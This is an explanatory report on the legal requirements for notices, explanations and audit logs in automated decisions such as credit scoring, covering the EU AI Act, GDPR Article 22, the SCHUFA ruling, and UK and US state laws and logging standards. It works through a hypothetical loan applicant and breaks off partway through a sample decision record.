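# Explanation and Audit-Trail Requirements for Automated Decision Systems

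## What the law asks for when software decides about people

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes wholly or largely by itself. Banks use them to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applications, welfare offices to award benefits and landlords to choose tenants. Laws in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere require these organisations to tell people about the software, give reasons, keep records and answer to public authorities. Legislators wrote these requirements decades apart and for different purposes, and an organisation that meets one may still breach another.

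In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman applies for a loan from a lender that bought its credit model from a software vendor. She is using 92% of the limit on her credit cards and opened her first account only fourteen months ago. The model gives her a low score, and the lender refuses her. She would have the same questions whether the lender was in Ohio or Ireland, but her legal rights would differ.

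### The parties and what they owe each other

The refused applicant is the affected person. The usual names for the two companies come from the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Here the vendor is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A lender that built its own model for its own use would be both. The authority with the power to check them is a market surveillance authority under the AI Act, a data protection regulator under European privacy law, and a financial regulator or a court in the United States.

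These parties can owe one another four things: notice, an explanation, documentation and records.

Notice means telling people that software is in use. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk AI system, one in the categories with the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. These categories include credit scoring of individuals. The duty applies even when the system only assists a human decision-maker. A sentence on the application form might satisfy this duty without telling the applicant anything about her own result.

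An explanation tells the affected person how and why a particular decision was made. *Article 86* gives her a right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. US law similarly requires a lender that refuses credit to state its specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official commentary on the US credit rules, applies this duty whether the lender relied on a loan officer's judgement or a scoring system.

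*Article 13* requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that may reduce that accuracy, and how to collect and read its logs. The instructions must also describe the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". That qualification matters a good deal to a lender deploying a vendor's system, because the lender owes the applicant an explanation while the vendor has most of the knowledge needed to write one. If the contract covers only a score, the lender may not discover the problem until an applicant first requests an explanation.

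The records that the law requires are for the authority. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of automatically logging events during operation, and Article 26 requires the deployer to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Under Article 21, if an authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must hand over the documents that demonstrate conformity and give access to the logs that the provider controls. The authority is then bound by confidentiality obligations. Article 21 does not give the applicant access to these documents or logs.

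### Explaining a system and explaining one decision

"Explanation" can mean an account of how a system works in general, which the lender could publish before anybody applies, or an account of what happened in a single case. Article 13 mostly requires general explanations from the vendor, while Article 86 and the US credit rules concern single cases.

How much they differ depends on the model. Suppose the vendor's product is a scorecard, a table that assigns points for each factor and adds them up. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 180.

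| Factor | The applicant | Points received | Most points available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limit in use | 92% | 10 | 70 |
| Length of credit history | 14 months | 15 | 60 |
| Late payments in the past two years | None | 75 | 75 |
| Credit applications in the past six months | One | 40 | 45 |
| **Total** | | **140** | **250** |

A general description of this system might read, "We consider your card use, the length of your credit history, late payments and recent applications." This is accurate but would not tell the applicant which of the four factors led to her refusal. She could work that out from the full points table and her own data. She lost 60 points on card use, 45 on her short history and hardly any elsewhere. Full marks for either card use or credit history would have raised her score past 180. A general description can therefore explain an individual decision, but only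 if it is complete, and a sentence in a leaflet is never complete enough to do this.

An explanation of one decision also does not describe the whole system. Told that card use and a short credit history counted against her, the applicant still does not know the pass mark, or whether the scorecard predicts badly for everyone with a short history. A regulator investigating discrimination would want the general account and a large number of cases, while the applicant wants to know about her own case, usually to dispute it or to do better next time. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that people who cannot see why an algorithm refused them cannot challenge an unfair, discriminatory or mistaken refusal. BEUC is an advocate, but the example supports this point, because even a full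 general description would not alert the applicant that the lender had her card balance wrong.

### Explanations and audit trails

An explanation is given to a person, who mostly has to take it on trust. An audit trail is the set of logs, documents and version records that lets an outsider reconstruct and check a decision. A lender can provide explanations without keeping an audit trail, and vice versa.

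A lender might refuse an applicant and send her a clear letter giving card use and length of credit history as the reasons. Four months later she replies that she had paid off most of her card balance before she applied. Resolving the dispute requires the balance the model received, the date and source of that figure, and the version of the model used that day, which the vendor has since replaced. If the lender kept only the letter, nobody can tell whether the data were out of date, the letter named the wrong factors, or the refusal was sound. A lawful letter can also contain very little detail. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. An inspector could not reconstruct a decision from that phrase, and the US rules cover record-keeping in a separate provision.

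Suppose instead that the lender sends no letter but keeps a detailed log of the time, model version, every input value, score, pass mark and result. An inspector can run the same inputs through the same version and confirm that they produce the same refusal. If the model is a scorecard, the inspector can also see why the applicant was refused. With a more complicated model, the inspector could prove that the software refused her but not explain what made the difference. The applicant would understand even less from a printout of several hundred input values.

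Article 12 of the AI Act lists three purposes for logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting the provider's monitoring of the product after sale, and supporting the deployer's monitoring of its operation. Explaining a result to the affected person is not among them. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, so a credit system's logs could serve all three purposes and still omit something needed for a letter explaining the decision to the applicant.

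Older law makes the same distinction. The US Congress's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976) entitled refused applicants to a statement of reasons from the lender. For the lender's credit-granting standards, the statute instead preserved discovery, the procedure by which a party to a case obtains documents from its opponent, leaving disputes over their disclosure to a court or agency.

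The explanation and audit-trail requirements do depend on each other in one respect. Without the stored inputs and model version, no one can test whether the reasons in the letter, however plausible, were the real ones.

### Scorecards, machine-learned models and language models

Some models are much harder to explain than others, but neither Article 86 nor the US credit rule sets a lower standard for them.

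A scorecard is the easy case. Each factor earns its points regardless of the others, and anyone who can add can check the result. (A simple scorecard may fall outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system, though the lender would still have to answer under other laws.)

A machine-learned model works out its own rules from past loans. One common type adds up the results of hundreds of small decision trees, each of which sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions. There is no longer a points table, because the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose the model estimates the risk of default at 5% for a person with low card use and a long history, 8% if only the card use is high, 7% if only the history is short, and 20% for our applicant, who has both problems. Lower card use alone would reduce her risk by 13 percentage points, and a longer history alone would reduce it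 by 12. Those reductions add up to 25 points, but her risk is only 15 points higher than that of the person with neither problem. There is no single correct figure for how much each factor contributed, and any method of dividing up the 15 points involves a choice that the lender may have to defend. The calculation itself is exact, though, and someone who has the model can run it again with one input changed.

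Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are harder still to explain. Developers train them to continue text, which sets billions of numerical values that nobody can read as rules about credit. A lender might give such a model the application form, a credit report and three months of bank statements and ask for a recommendation. The model has no fixed list of factors, so anything in the file could influence the output, including the phrasing of a covering note. The same file may also produce a different recommendation on a second run, depending on the settings, and a vendor that hosts the model can change or withdraw the version the lender used. The model will write a fluent paragraph of reasons on request, but that paragraph is more output from the same model and may not match what drove the recommendation. The lender therefore has no assurance that those reasons are true, whereas it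 could calculate reasons from a scorecard with a little arithmetic.

### How the requirements developed

An early duty to give reasons came from US civil rights law rather than concern about computers. In 1976 Congress extended its ban on credit discrimination to race, colour, religion, national origin and age, among other grounds. It also required lenders to notify applicants of a decision within thirty days and to give refused applicants specific reasons. The rule on reasons took effect a year later. The same statute covered credit scoring, allowing an "empirically derived credit system" to consider age if the system was statistically sound and did not count an elderly applicant's age against them. French law, by contrast, addressed computers directly. The *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* (1978) prohibited public and private bodies from basing a decision that appraises human conduct solely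 on automatic processing that describes a person's profile or personality. It also entitled people to know and dispute "the data and logic used" in automatic processing when its results are asserted against them, and it created a national commission to supervise the field.

Both French ideas reappear in Directive 95/46/EC, the European Union's 1995 data protection law. It gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of personal aspects such as creditworthiness, and a right to "knowledge of the logic involved". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive and has applied since May 2018, changed the wording to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and lawyers argued for years over whether that meant a general description or the reasons for one decision. The AI Act, published in July 2024, added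 the separate right in Article 86 and the duties on documentation and logs. Its timetable has since been delayed, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the rules for credit scoring and similar high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027.

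## Finding out whether a system is covered

The lender that refused the applicant cannot plan its records or letters until it knows which laws apply to its software. Under European and British data protection law and California's regulations, coverage depends on how much a person took part in the decision. Under the EU AI Act it depends mainly on the purpose for which the provider supplies the system, and under Colorado's new statute on how much the software's output affected the result. Some of these laws can therefore cover a system that others don't, and a change in office routine can affect which ones apply even if the code stays the same.

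### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using software to evaluate something about a person from their data, such as their finances, health or reliability. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect.

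An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, the lender's decisions still count as "solely" automated if an employee merely presses a button before each refusal goes out. For human involvement to count, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. The guidelines were less helpful where one company calculates a score and another makes the decision, because the first can say that it decides nothing and the second can say that its own staff decided.

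### When the score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, was in roughly that position. It sells banks a score estimating how likely a person is to meet future payments. After a bank refused a loan based on SCHUFA's information, the applicant asked the agency what information it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions. The dispute reached an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU Court of Justice.

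In its judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, which SCHUFA produced by profiling, with nobody intervening. To assess the effect on the applicant, it relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an account of the logic from the agency, because the agency would have made no decision, and the bank would generally not have that account to give.

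The court set no figure for "strongly". If a bank lends to 5 out of every 1,000 applicants whose scores fall below its threshold, it is hard to deny that the score determines the outcome. If it lends to 300, the bank has a much better argument that the score does not. But the rate of agreement is imperfect evidence, because a careful loan officer working independently will often agree with an accurate score.

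The judgment applies most directly to credit bureaus. If the lender in our example runs the vendor's model itself, or the vendor runs it on the lender's instructions, the lender alone is responsible for both the score and the refusal. But the court's reasoning also weakens the defence that an employee made the final decision, at least where that employee almost never departs from the score.

### The Austrian energy case

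The Austrian data protection authority applied the judgment outside banking on 25 September 2025. The facts come from the trade news site PPC Land. An energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, checked new customers through an automatic connection to the credit agency KSV1870. An intermediary submitted an application for the complainant at 13:25 on 17 October 2023. The supplier's system sent a welcome message at 13:29 and a rejection for insufficient creditworthiness at 13:30. KSV1870 had given the complainant a risk score of 403, corresponding to a 3.53% chance of default within twelve months. After a complaint, the agency recalculated the score as 337, or 1.98%, with no obvious change in the underlying data.

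KSV1870 argued that its scores were only recommendations. The authority found that the supplier had relied on them exclusively, so the scoring was itself an automated decision. None of the exceptions applied, because KSV1870 could not show explicit consent or contractual necessity, and the Austrian trade rules on credit agencies did not authorise the practice. The authority barred KSV1870 from calculating scores for automated decisions of this kind without explicit consent.

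The authority treated the supplier more favourably, accepting that automation was necessary for its contracts but ordering it to explain its decisions and let customers challenge them. The supplier received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month and calculated that checking them by hand, at 30 minutes each, would take about 18 full-time employees. That matches the lower figure; 10,000 applications would need about 30. The supplier may therefore automate a refusal that depends on a score the agency may not calculate without consent. This is awkward, but it follows from the wording of the contract exception, which covers only a contract between the affected person and the organisation making the automated decision. PPC Land reported that both companies were likely to appeal, so other agencies should be cautious about treating the decision as settled law.

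### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The supplier's argument about staffing costs is also central to a dispute over Article 22. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to replace the "right not to be subject to" such decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. The three exceptions would become those conditions, but an organisation could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

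Member states in the Council resisted part of this. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note dated 17 April, describes a compromise that keeps the existing structure of a prohibition with limited exemptions. The draft keeps the Commission's point about necessity in its preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them as an article does. The preamble would clarify that automation need not be the only possible way of taking the decision.

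The argument for the change is that a strict reading of "necessary" would make the contract exception useless. Automation would never be necessary for a loan, for example, because a lender can always hire more loan officers. The change would also spare businesses from arguing the point country by country. The argument against it is that "necessary" loses most of its meaning if it doesn't matter whether a human could make the decision, since nearly any business can show that software is cheaper. Replacing a right with a list of permitted uses might also lead courts to read the exceptions more broadly, although the Court of Justice already treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if no one invokes it.

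The necessity clause probably matters more than the structure, and the Council's draft of it gives the Commission much of what it wanted, in a weaker form. The Austrian decision suggests that the change would mostly confirm what some authorities already accept, but also that businesses can manage without it. As of December 2026 the change had not become law. It needs the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, and the existing wording applies in the meantime.

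### The United Kingdom's "meaningful human involvement"

The United Kingdom has rewritten its version of the test. Since 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. If a lender's employee sees little besides a credit score, this factor weighs toward finding that the employee's involvement was not meaningful.

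Coverage also restricts organisations less in Britain. EU law prohibits solely automated refusals unless an exception applies, while British law generally permits them if the organisation provides safeguards. Britain keeps a stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

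A lender cannot avoid the AI Act by involving a person in the decision. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration. The entry that concerns our lender covers AI systems intended to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except those used to detect financial fraud. Other entries cover the selection of job applicants and decisions about public benefits. No entry specifically covers private landlords' choice of tenants, but a landlord who uses an AI credit score would fall under the credit entry.

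Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must meet at least one of four conditions. In a loan department, these might cover:

- software that sorts incoming documents by type (a narrow procedural task);
- a tool that tidies the wording of an assessment a loan officer has already finished (improving completed human work);
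- a program that flags decisions departing from an officer's usual pattern, without replacing the officer's assessment;
- a tool that translates or indexes bank statements before an officer reads them (a preparatory task).

Credit-scoring systems can't use these exemptions, because scoring a person's creditworthiness is profiling, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Providers that claim an exemption must document their assessment and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a simplified form, according to the law firm Cooley.

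The lender still has to check whether its model is an "AI system". Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its input how to generate its output, and the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A machine-learned credit model clearly qualifies. A scorecard probably does not if a manager chose its points from experience, and it is a borderline case if a statistician derived them from past loans. A lender that uses a general-purpose chatbot to judge creditworthiness has changed the system's intended purpose, so the Act treats the lender as the provider, with a provider's responsibilities.

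Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. Cooley points out that a provider that lawfully put a model on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying the same model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. A vendor that refits its credit model to new loan data every year will have to judge whether refitting counts as such a change.

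Cooley also lists a deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date applied to systems in use before the general deadline, so a welfare office buying a new system may not have until 2030.

### California and Colorado

California's regulations on automated decision-making, made under the state's consumer privacy law, take the same approach as Article 22 but say more about what the human reviewer must do. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, must examine it along with any other relevant information, and must have the power to change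 the decision as a result. The duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027 and apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or data on 100,000 consumers or households.

California's regulations list lending as a significant decision, but they won't cover many loan decisions. The underlying privacy law exempts personal information that financial institutions handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. This exemption applies to most of the information a consumer lender holds about an applicant. The regulations matter more for the lender's hiring decisions.

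Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* has a broader test. It applies to technology that processes personal data and generates output used "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The output must also "materially influence" a consequential decision on a subject such as lending, employment, housing or insurance. This means it must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trifling one) and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The law excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses, fraud prevention, spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning, and tools used only to summarise or organise information for human review.

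Unlike the AI Act, Colorado's statute has no general exception for simple methods, so it can cover ordinary scorecard software. It has no size threshold and includes nonprofits. It also covers some pricing decisions. A lender that offered an applicant a loan at a much worse rate could be covered if the terms were likely to limit her access to credit in practice, whereas California's rules cover only the provision or denial of a service.

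The practical meaning of "non-de minimis" is still under discussion. The state attorney general published draft rules in August 2026 with two alternative standards, which the law firm blog Byte Back (2026) compares. One would disregard an output only if its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental. The other, more lenient standard would disregard any output that was not a substantial factor. To show that an output was not a substantial factor, a lender would point to a decision-maker who understood the subject, analysed other information, gave it significantly more weight than the output and had the authority to decide differently.

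The revised draft of 6 October adopts the more lenient standard but adds a presumption, according to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. An output about the individual that the decision-maker reviewed counts as a material influence if it is "consistent with the outcome". The organisation can rebut this with evidence made at the time, such as proof of an independent review. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and covers cases where a trained reviewer reached the same view independently. The objection is partly fair, since agreement alone proves little. But only the organisation has evidence of what its reviewer did, and without a presumption the attorney general would have to prove what the reviewer was thinking.

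### The lender under each test

Suppose the lender does business in all of these places and its model counts as an AI system. At first the software refuses the applicant by itself. The lender then changes its procedure so that a clerk approves each refusal. The clerk has the full file, understands the score and can overturn the software.

| Test | Applies from | Covered if the software refuses her alone? | Covered if a clerk approves the refusal? |
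|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | Yes, and lawful only under one of the exceptions | No, if the clerk genuinely reconsiders the case |
| UK, meaningful human involvement | February 2026, in its present form | Yes, but generally lawful with safeguards | No, if the involvement is meaningful |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| California, "substantially replace" | 1 January 2027 | Meets the test, but the exemption for financial data probably applies | No, if the clerk meets all three conditions |
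| Colorado, "materially influence" | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Probably; under the October draft the lender would have to rebut a presumption |

The clerk's involvement can change the answers for the GDPR, the United Kingdom and California. The AI Act answer stays the same because the model still evaluates creditworthiness. In Colorado, the presumption would apply whenever the clerk approved a refusal that the software recommended, because the result would be consistent with the output. The lender would then need to show that the clerk had relied mainly on something else.

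How the clerk reviews decisions matters more than simply having one. Someone who approves 160 refusals in an eight-hour day has three minutes for each. If that person has overturned none of them in a year, the lender will struggle to show meaningful involvement under any of these laws, and the answers on coverage will be the same as if the software had decided alone. In the United States, the lender's federal duty to give reasons for a refusal applies with or without meaningful human involvement.

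### Whether Colorado's law will be enforced

Colorado's answer is also the least certain because of litigation. The state passed its first AI act in 2024, with broad duties to manage the risk of algorithmic discrimination, and postponed its start to 30 June 2026. That act never applied, because the governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026. The new act covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

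xAI, which develops the Grok language model, sued on 9 April to have the 2024 act declared unconstitutional. The US Justice Department moved to join the case later that month, its first intervention against state AI rules according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the act compelled and authorised discrimination based on race, sex and other protected characteristics. The replacement drops the duties that argument targeted, so the department would probably need a different argument to challenge the new law.

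The lawsuit still affects the new act. On 27 April the court ordered the attorney general not to start enforcement over violations of the 2024 act or of any replacement passed in the same legislative session. The order covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* puts xAI's deadline for that request at 11 June 2026, counting 28 days from the new act. However, the order (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026) counts the 28 days from "final adoption of rulemaking", which more naturally means the attorney general's final rules. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended in October.

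On that reading, the new act will take effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general, the only official who can enforce it, will still be unable to act on early violations. A lender would be unwise to rely on this, since the court could change its order.

The rules are late too. The statute requires the attorney general to adopt rules on notices and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, and the office held its public hearing on 26 October. Business groups asked for more time, while the privacy organisation EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. No final text had been reported by early December. The attorney general has said that enforcement will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw notes that this promise is not binding.

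Federal pressure on state AI laws extends beyond this case. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* connects the intervention to a December 2025 executive order, which set up a task force to litigate against such laws, and to a legislative framework that the administration published in March 2026. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that a further federal proposal in July singled out Colorado's 2024 act even though the state had already repealed it. The Justice Department also backed xAI against a Minnesota ban on software that creates fake nude images. On 4 September a court refused to block that law, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue, so the ruling offers little guidance on Colorado. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records an appeal. An executive order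 cannot repeal a state statute, so for now the lender has to treat both states' rules as law.

### Comparable tests elsewhere

Other countries mostly use a version of the "solely automated" test, but the consequences differ. In Quebec, since September 2023, a business that makes a decision based exclusively on automated processing must tell the person and, on request, give the reasons and the main factors. Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including those about their credit profile, but in 2019 the president vetoed a provision that would have required a human to carry out the review. Since March 2024, South Korea has given people the right to an explanation of fully automated decisions and, where the effect is significant, the right to refuse them. Its separate AI law, in force since January 2026, resembles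 the EU's in listing loan screening among high-impact uses. Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, a person can demand an explanation of any automated decision with a major effect on her rights and interests, but can refuse the decision only if it was made solely by automated means. A clerk's approval could therefore remove a Chinese applicant's right to refuse a decision without affecting her right to an explanation.

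## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

Once the lender knows which laws cover its credit model, it has to keep enough evidence of each decision to explain and defend it later. Under the AI Act, the vendor must build logging into the system and document the design, and the vendor and the lender must each keep the logs they control. Both could meet all these duties and still be unable to work out why the software refused a particular applicant.

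### The record-keeping duties in the AI Act

Article 12 requires a logging capability that lasts for the system's lifetime and, in the European Commission's text, makes the system traceable to a degree "appropriate to the intended purpose". The article doesn't require anyone to switch the logging on, but the lender would probably have to, because Article 26 obliges it to follow the vendor's instructions for use.

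*Record-keeping*, aai-institute's technical guide to the Act, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, for which logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. A lender that logged the same items would have some inputs and the name of a reviewer, but no score, pass mark or reasons.

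Article 11 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also requires the vendor to write technical documentation before it sells the system and to keep it up to date. The documentation includes the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data, the test results and the changes made over time. Small companies may use a simplified form, and this year's amendments simplify documentation for somewhat larger companies too, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An inspector could learn from these documents why the vendor gave card use up to 70 points, but would find nothing in them about the applicant's card.

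The instructions for use under Article 13 connect the two kinds of record, because they cover how the deployer should handle the logs. A vendor could meet this duty with a short description of file formats, so before signing, the lender should ask for a sample log of one refusal and check whether its own staff can explain the refusal from it.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after placing the system on the market. The minimum for logs is only six months, both for providers, according to activeMind.legal's reprint of *Article 19*, and for deployers, according to the European Commission's text of Article 26(6). Banks and other financial institutions with internal governance duties under EU financial law keep the logs as part of the records that law already requires, so other rules may require them to keep the logs longer.

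Each company's duty extends only to logs "under their control". A lender that runs the model on its own computers probably controls all the logs, but if the vendor hosts the model and returns a score, the vendor may hold the only detailed log. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, warns that relying on the vendor's logging alone is risky because a system often outlasts the service contract. The advice is sound, though a vendor has an obvious interest in it, because a lender that changes vendors in June may still receive complaints in November about decisions from March.

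### Whether a log that meets Article 12 could explain a refusal

Suppose the vendor designs its log only for Article 12's three purposes (detecting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring after sale, and monitoring in use) and writes one entry a day. The entry for 6 March 2028 shows that the system processed 412 applications and refused 131. The average score was 186, two requests for credit data failed, and the same version of the model ran all day. Average card use was three percentage points higher than in the training data.

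The vendor could use such entries to notice that applicants had begun to differ from the people in its training data. The lender could watch the refusal rate, and either company could see when the model changed. But the applicant appears only as one of 131 people in a total, so nobody could tell her anything about her own refusal, even though the entries arguably serve all three purposes.

A regulator might reply that this log is not detailed enough even for Article 12. The log must help identify risks, including those to fundamental rights, and daily averages could easily hide discrimination against a small group. I expect this argument to succeed for credit scoring, where the harm falls on individuals.

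Even a log with an entry for each case might record only "application 48213, score 140, refused". From that entry, the lender could tell the applicant her score but not why it refused her.

The lender needs fuller records because Article 86 requires it to explain the decision, whatever Article 12 requires of the vendor. It would do best to start with the questions that an applicant, a judge or its own complaints staff might ask, and then have the contract require the data needed to answer them.

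### What the two draft standards would add

Standards bodies are writing two documents to provide the technical detail that Article 12 lacks. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems in general, and prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard written for the AI Act. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard supplies the technical foundation, and the European one refers to it and connects it to the legal requirements.

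The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), defines an event broadly as a change of state or circumstances, such as a change in inputs, accuracy, security status or data quality. An expected change that fails to happen also counts. For example, if the credit bureau's monthly update doesn't arrive, that is an event worth logging, because every score that day may depend on old balances.

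A provider cannot record every change, so it has to choose what to record based on risk. It identifies situations that could cause harm and sets the level of traceability according to their characteristics. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. A loan refusal is often reversible because the lender can reconsider. But an applicant who lost a house because of the refusal cannot get it back, and a provider that took this seriously would have trouble justifying keeping logs for only six months.

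The draft is less helpful on explanations. For Article 12, it describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. That description does not mention the affected person. The contents list has headings for events that indicate hazards, indicate substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and help the deployer monitor the system, but none for explaining a decision to the person concerned.

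The international draft has a wider view of what logs are for. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the version that went out for comment in November 2025, mentions "decision review" and "user redress" among the possible uses. A log entry can include:

- the time of the event;
- the component or person that produced the entry;
- a code for the type of event, such as an error or a user's override;
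- the data themselves, such as input features and output values;
- a mark of how serious the event is.

Most of this is optional. The draft requires the system to connect related events and entries only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. It groups the events that trigger logging under ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. These events range from software errors and unusual inputs to signs of bias. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, lists mainly error codes, failed operations and recovery steps to log, along with times and identifiers. These records would be valuable after a breakdown, but the refusal in our example didn't involve one, and an engineer could follow the summary closely without storing the applicant's card balance.

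VDE reports that the draft reserves long-term storage for logs that an organisation needs for regulatory or legal purposes, and that these logs need secure backups. The organisation must decide who may read, write and delete entries, and identify what it needs to protect the logs' integrity and confidentiality. It must also document any limits that privacy places on logging and how the system copes with a failure such as a full log memory. This matters because a system that keeps refusing people after its log has filled up leaves no evidence of those refusals.

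### The standards' legal status

Neither logging standard has legal effect under the AI Act yet. Smith reported in June 2026 that the international standard had reached its final draft, and *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists the European adoption as a final draft too. The enquiry on prEN 18229-1, in which national members comment and vote, began on 28 May 2026. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC plan to publish both standards in May and June 2027, about six months before the high-risk rules apply to credit scoring.

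An exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows an AI standard with a positive enquiry to be published without a final vote, which could save some time. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version, so vendors may have to build to a first edition with known faults that have not yet been corrected.

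European standards bodies develop harmonised standards at the Commission's request, but a standard has no legal effect under the AI Act just because those bodies publish it. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to its reply on the European Ombudsman's website. Under Article 40, as restated in the Commission's request for the standards, authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The standard on quality management, EN 18286, completed this process on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. Its enquiry started in late 2025, so at a similar pace the logging standard would reach the same point around the middle of 2027.

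The presumption would help the vendor considerably, since an authority that doubted the vendor's logging would have to show what was wrong with it. It would help the lender much less, because the request concerns Articles 9 to 15 and the duty to explain an individual decision is in Article 86. A lender whose system keeps logs that meet the standard could still break the law by not giving the applicant a proper explanation.

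### A record of one refusal

The record below contains what the lender would need to reconstruct the refusal. It uses the points scorecard from earlier because the arithmetic is easy to check. We assume that the scorecard counts as an AI system. The applicant is in Ireland.

| Field | Entry | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Application and time | No. 48213; software decided on 6 March 2028 at 10:42:09 UTC | Which data, model and policy applied at that moment |
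| Inputs as received | Card balance €4,600, limit €5,000 (92%); credit history 14 months; no late payments; one recent application | Whether the lender had her details right |
| Source and date of the inputs | Credit bureau report, fetched at 10:42:07; card balance as of 31 January 2028 | Whether a wrong figure came from the bureau or the lender, or was simply old |
| Model version | Scorecard 3.2, with a code that identifies the exact file | Which model to run again when checking the score |
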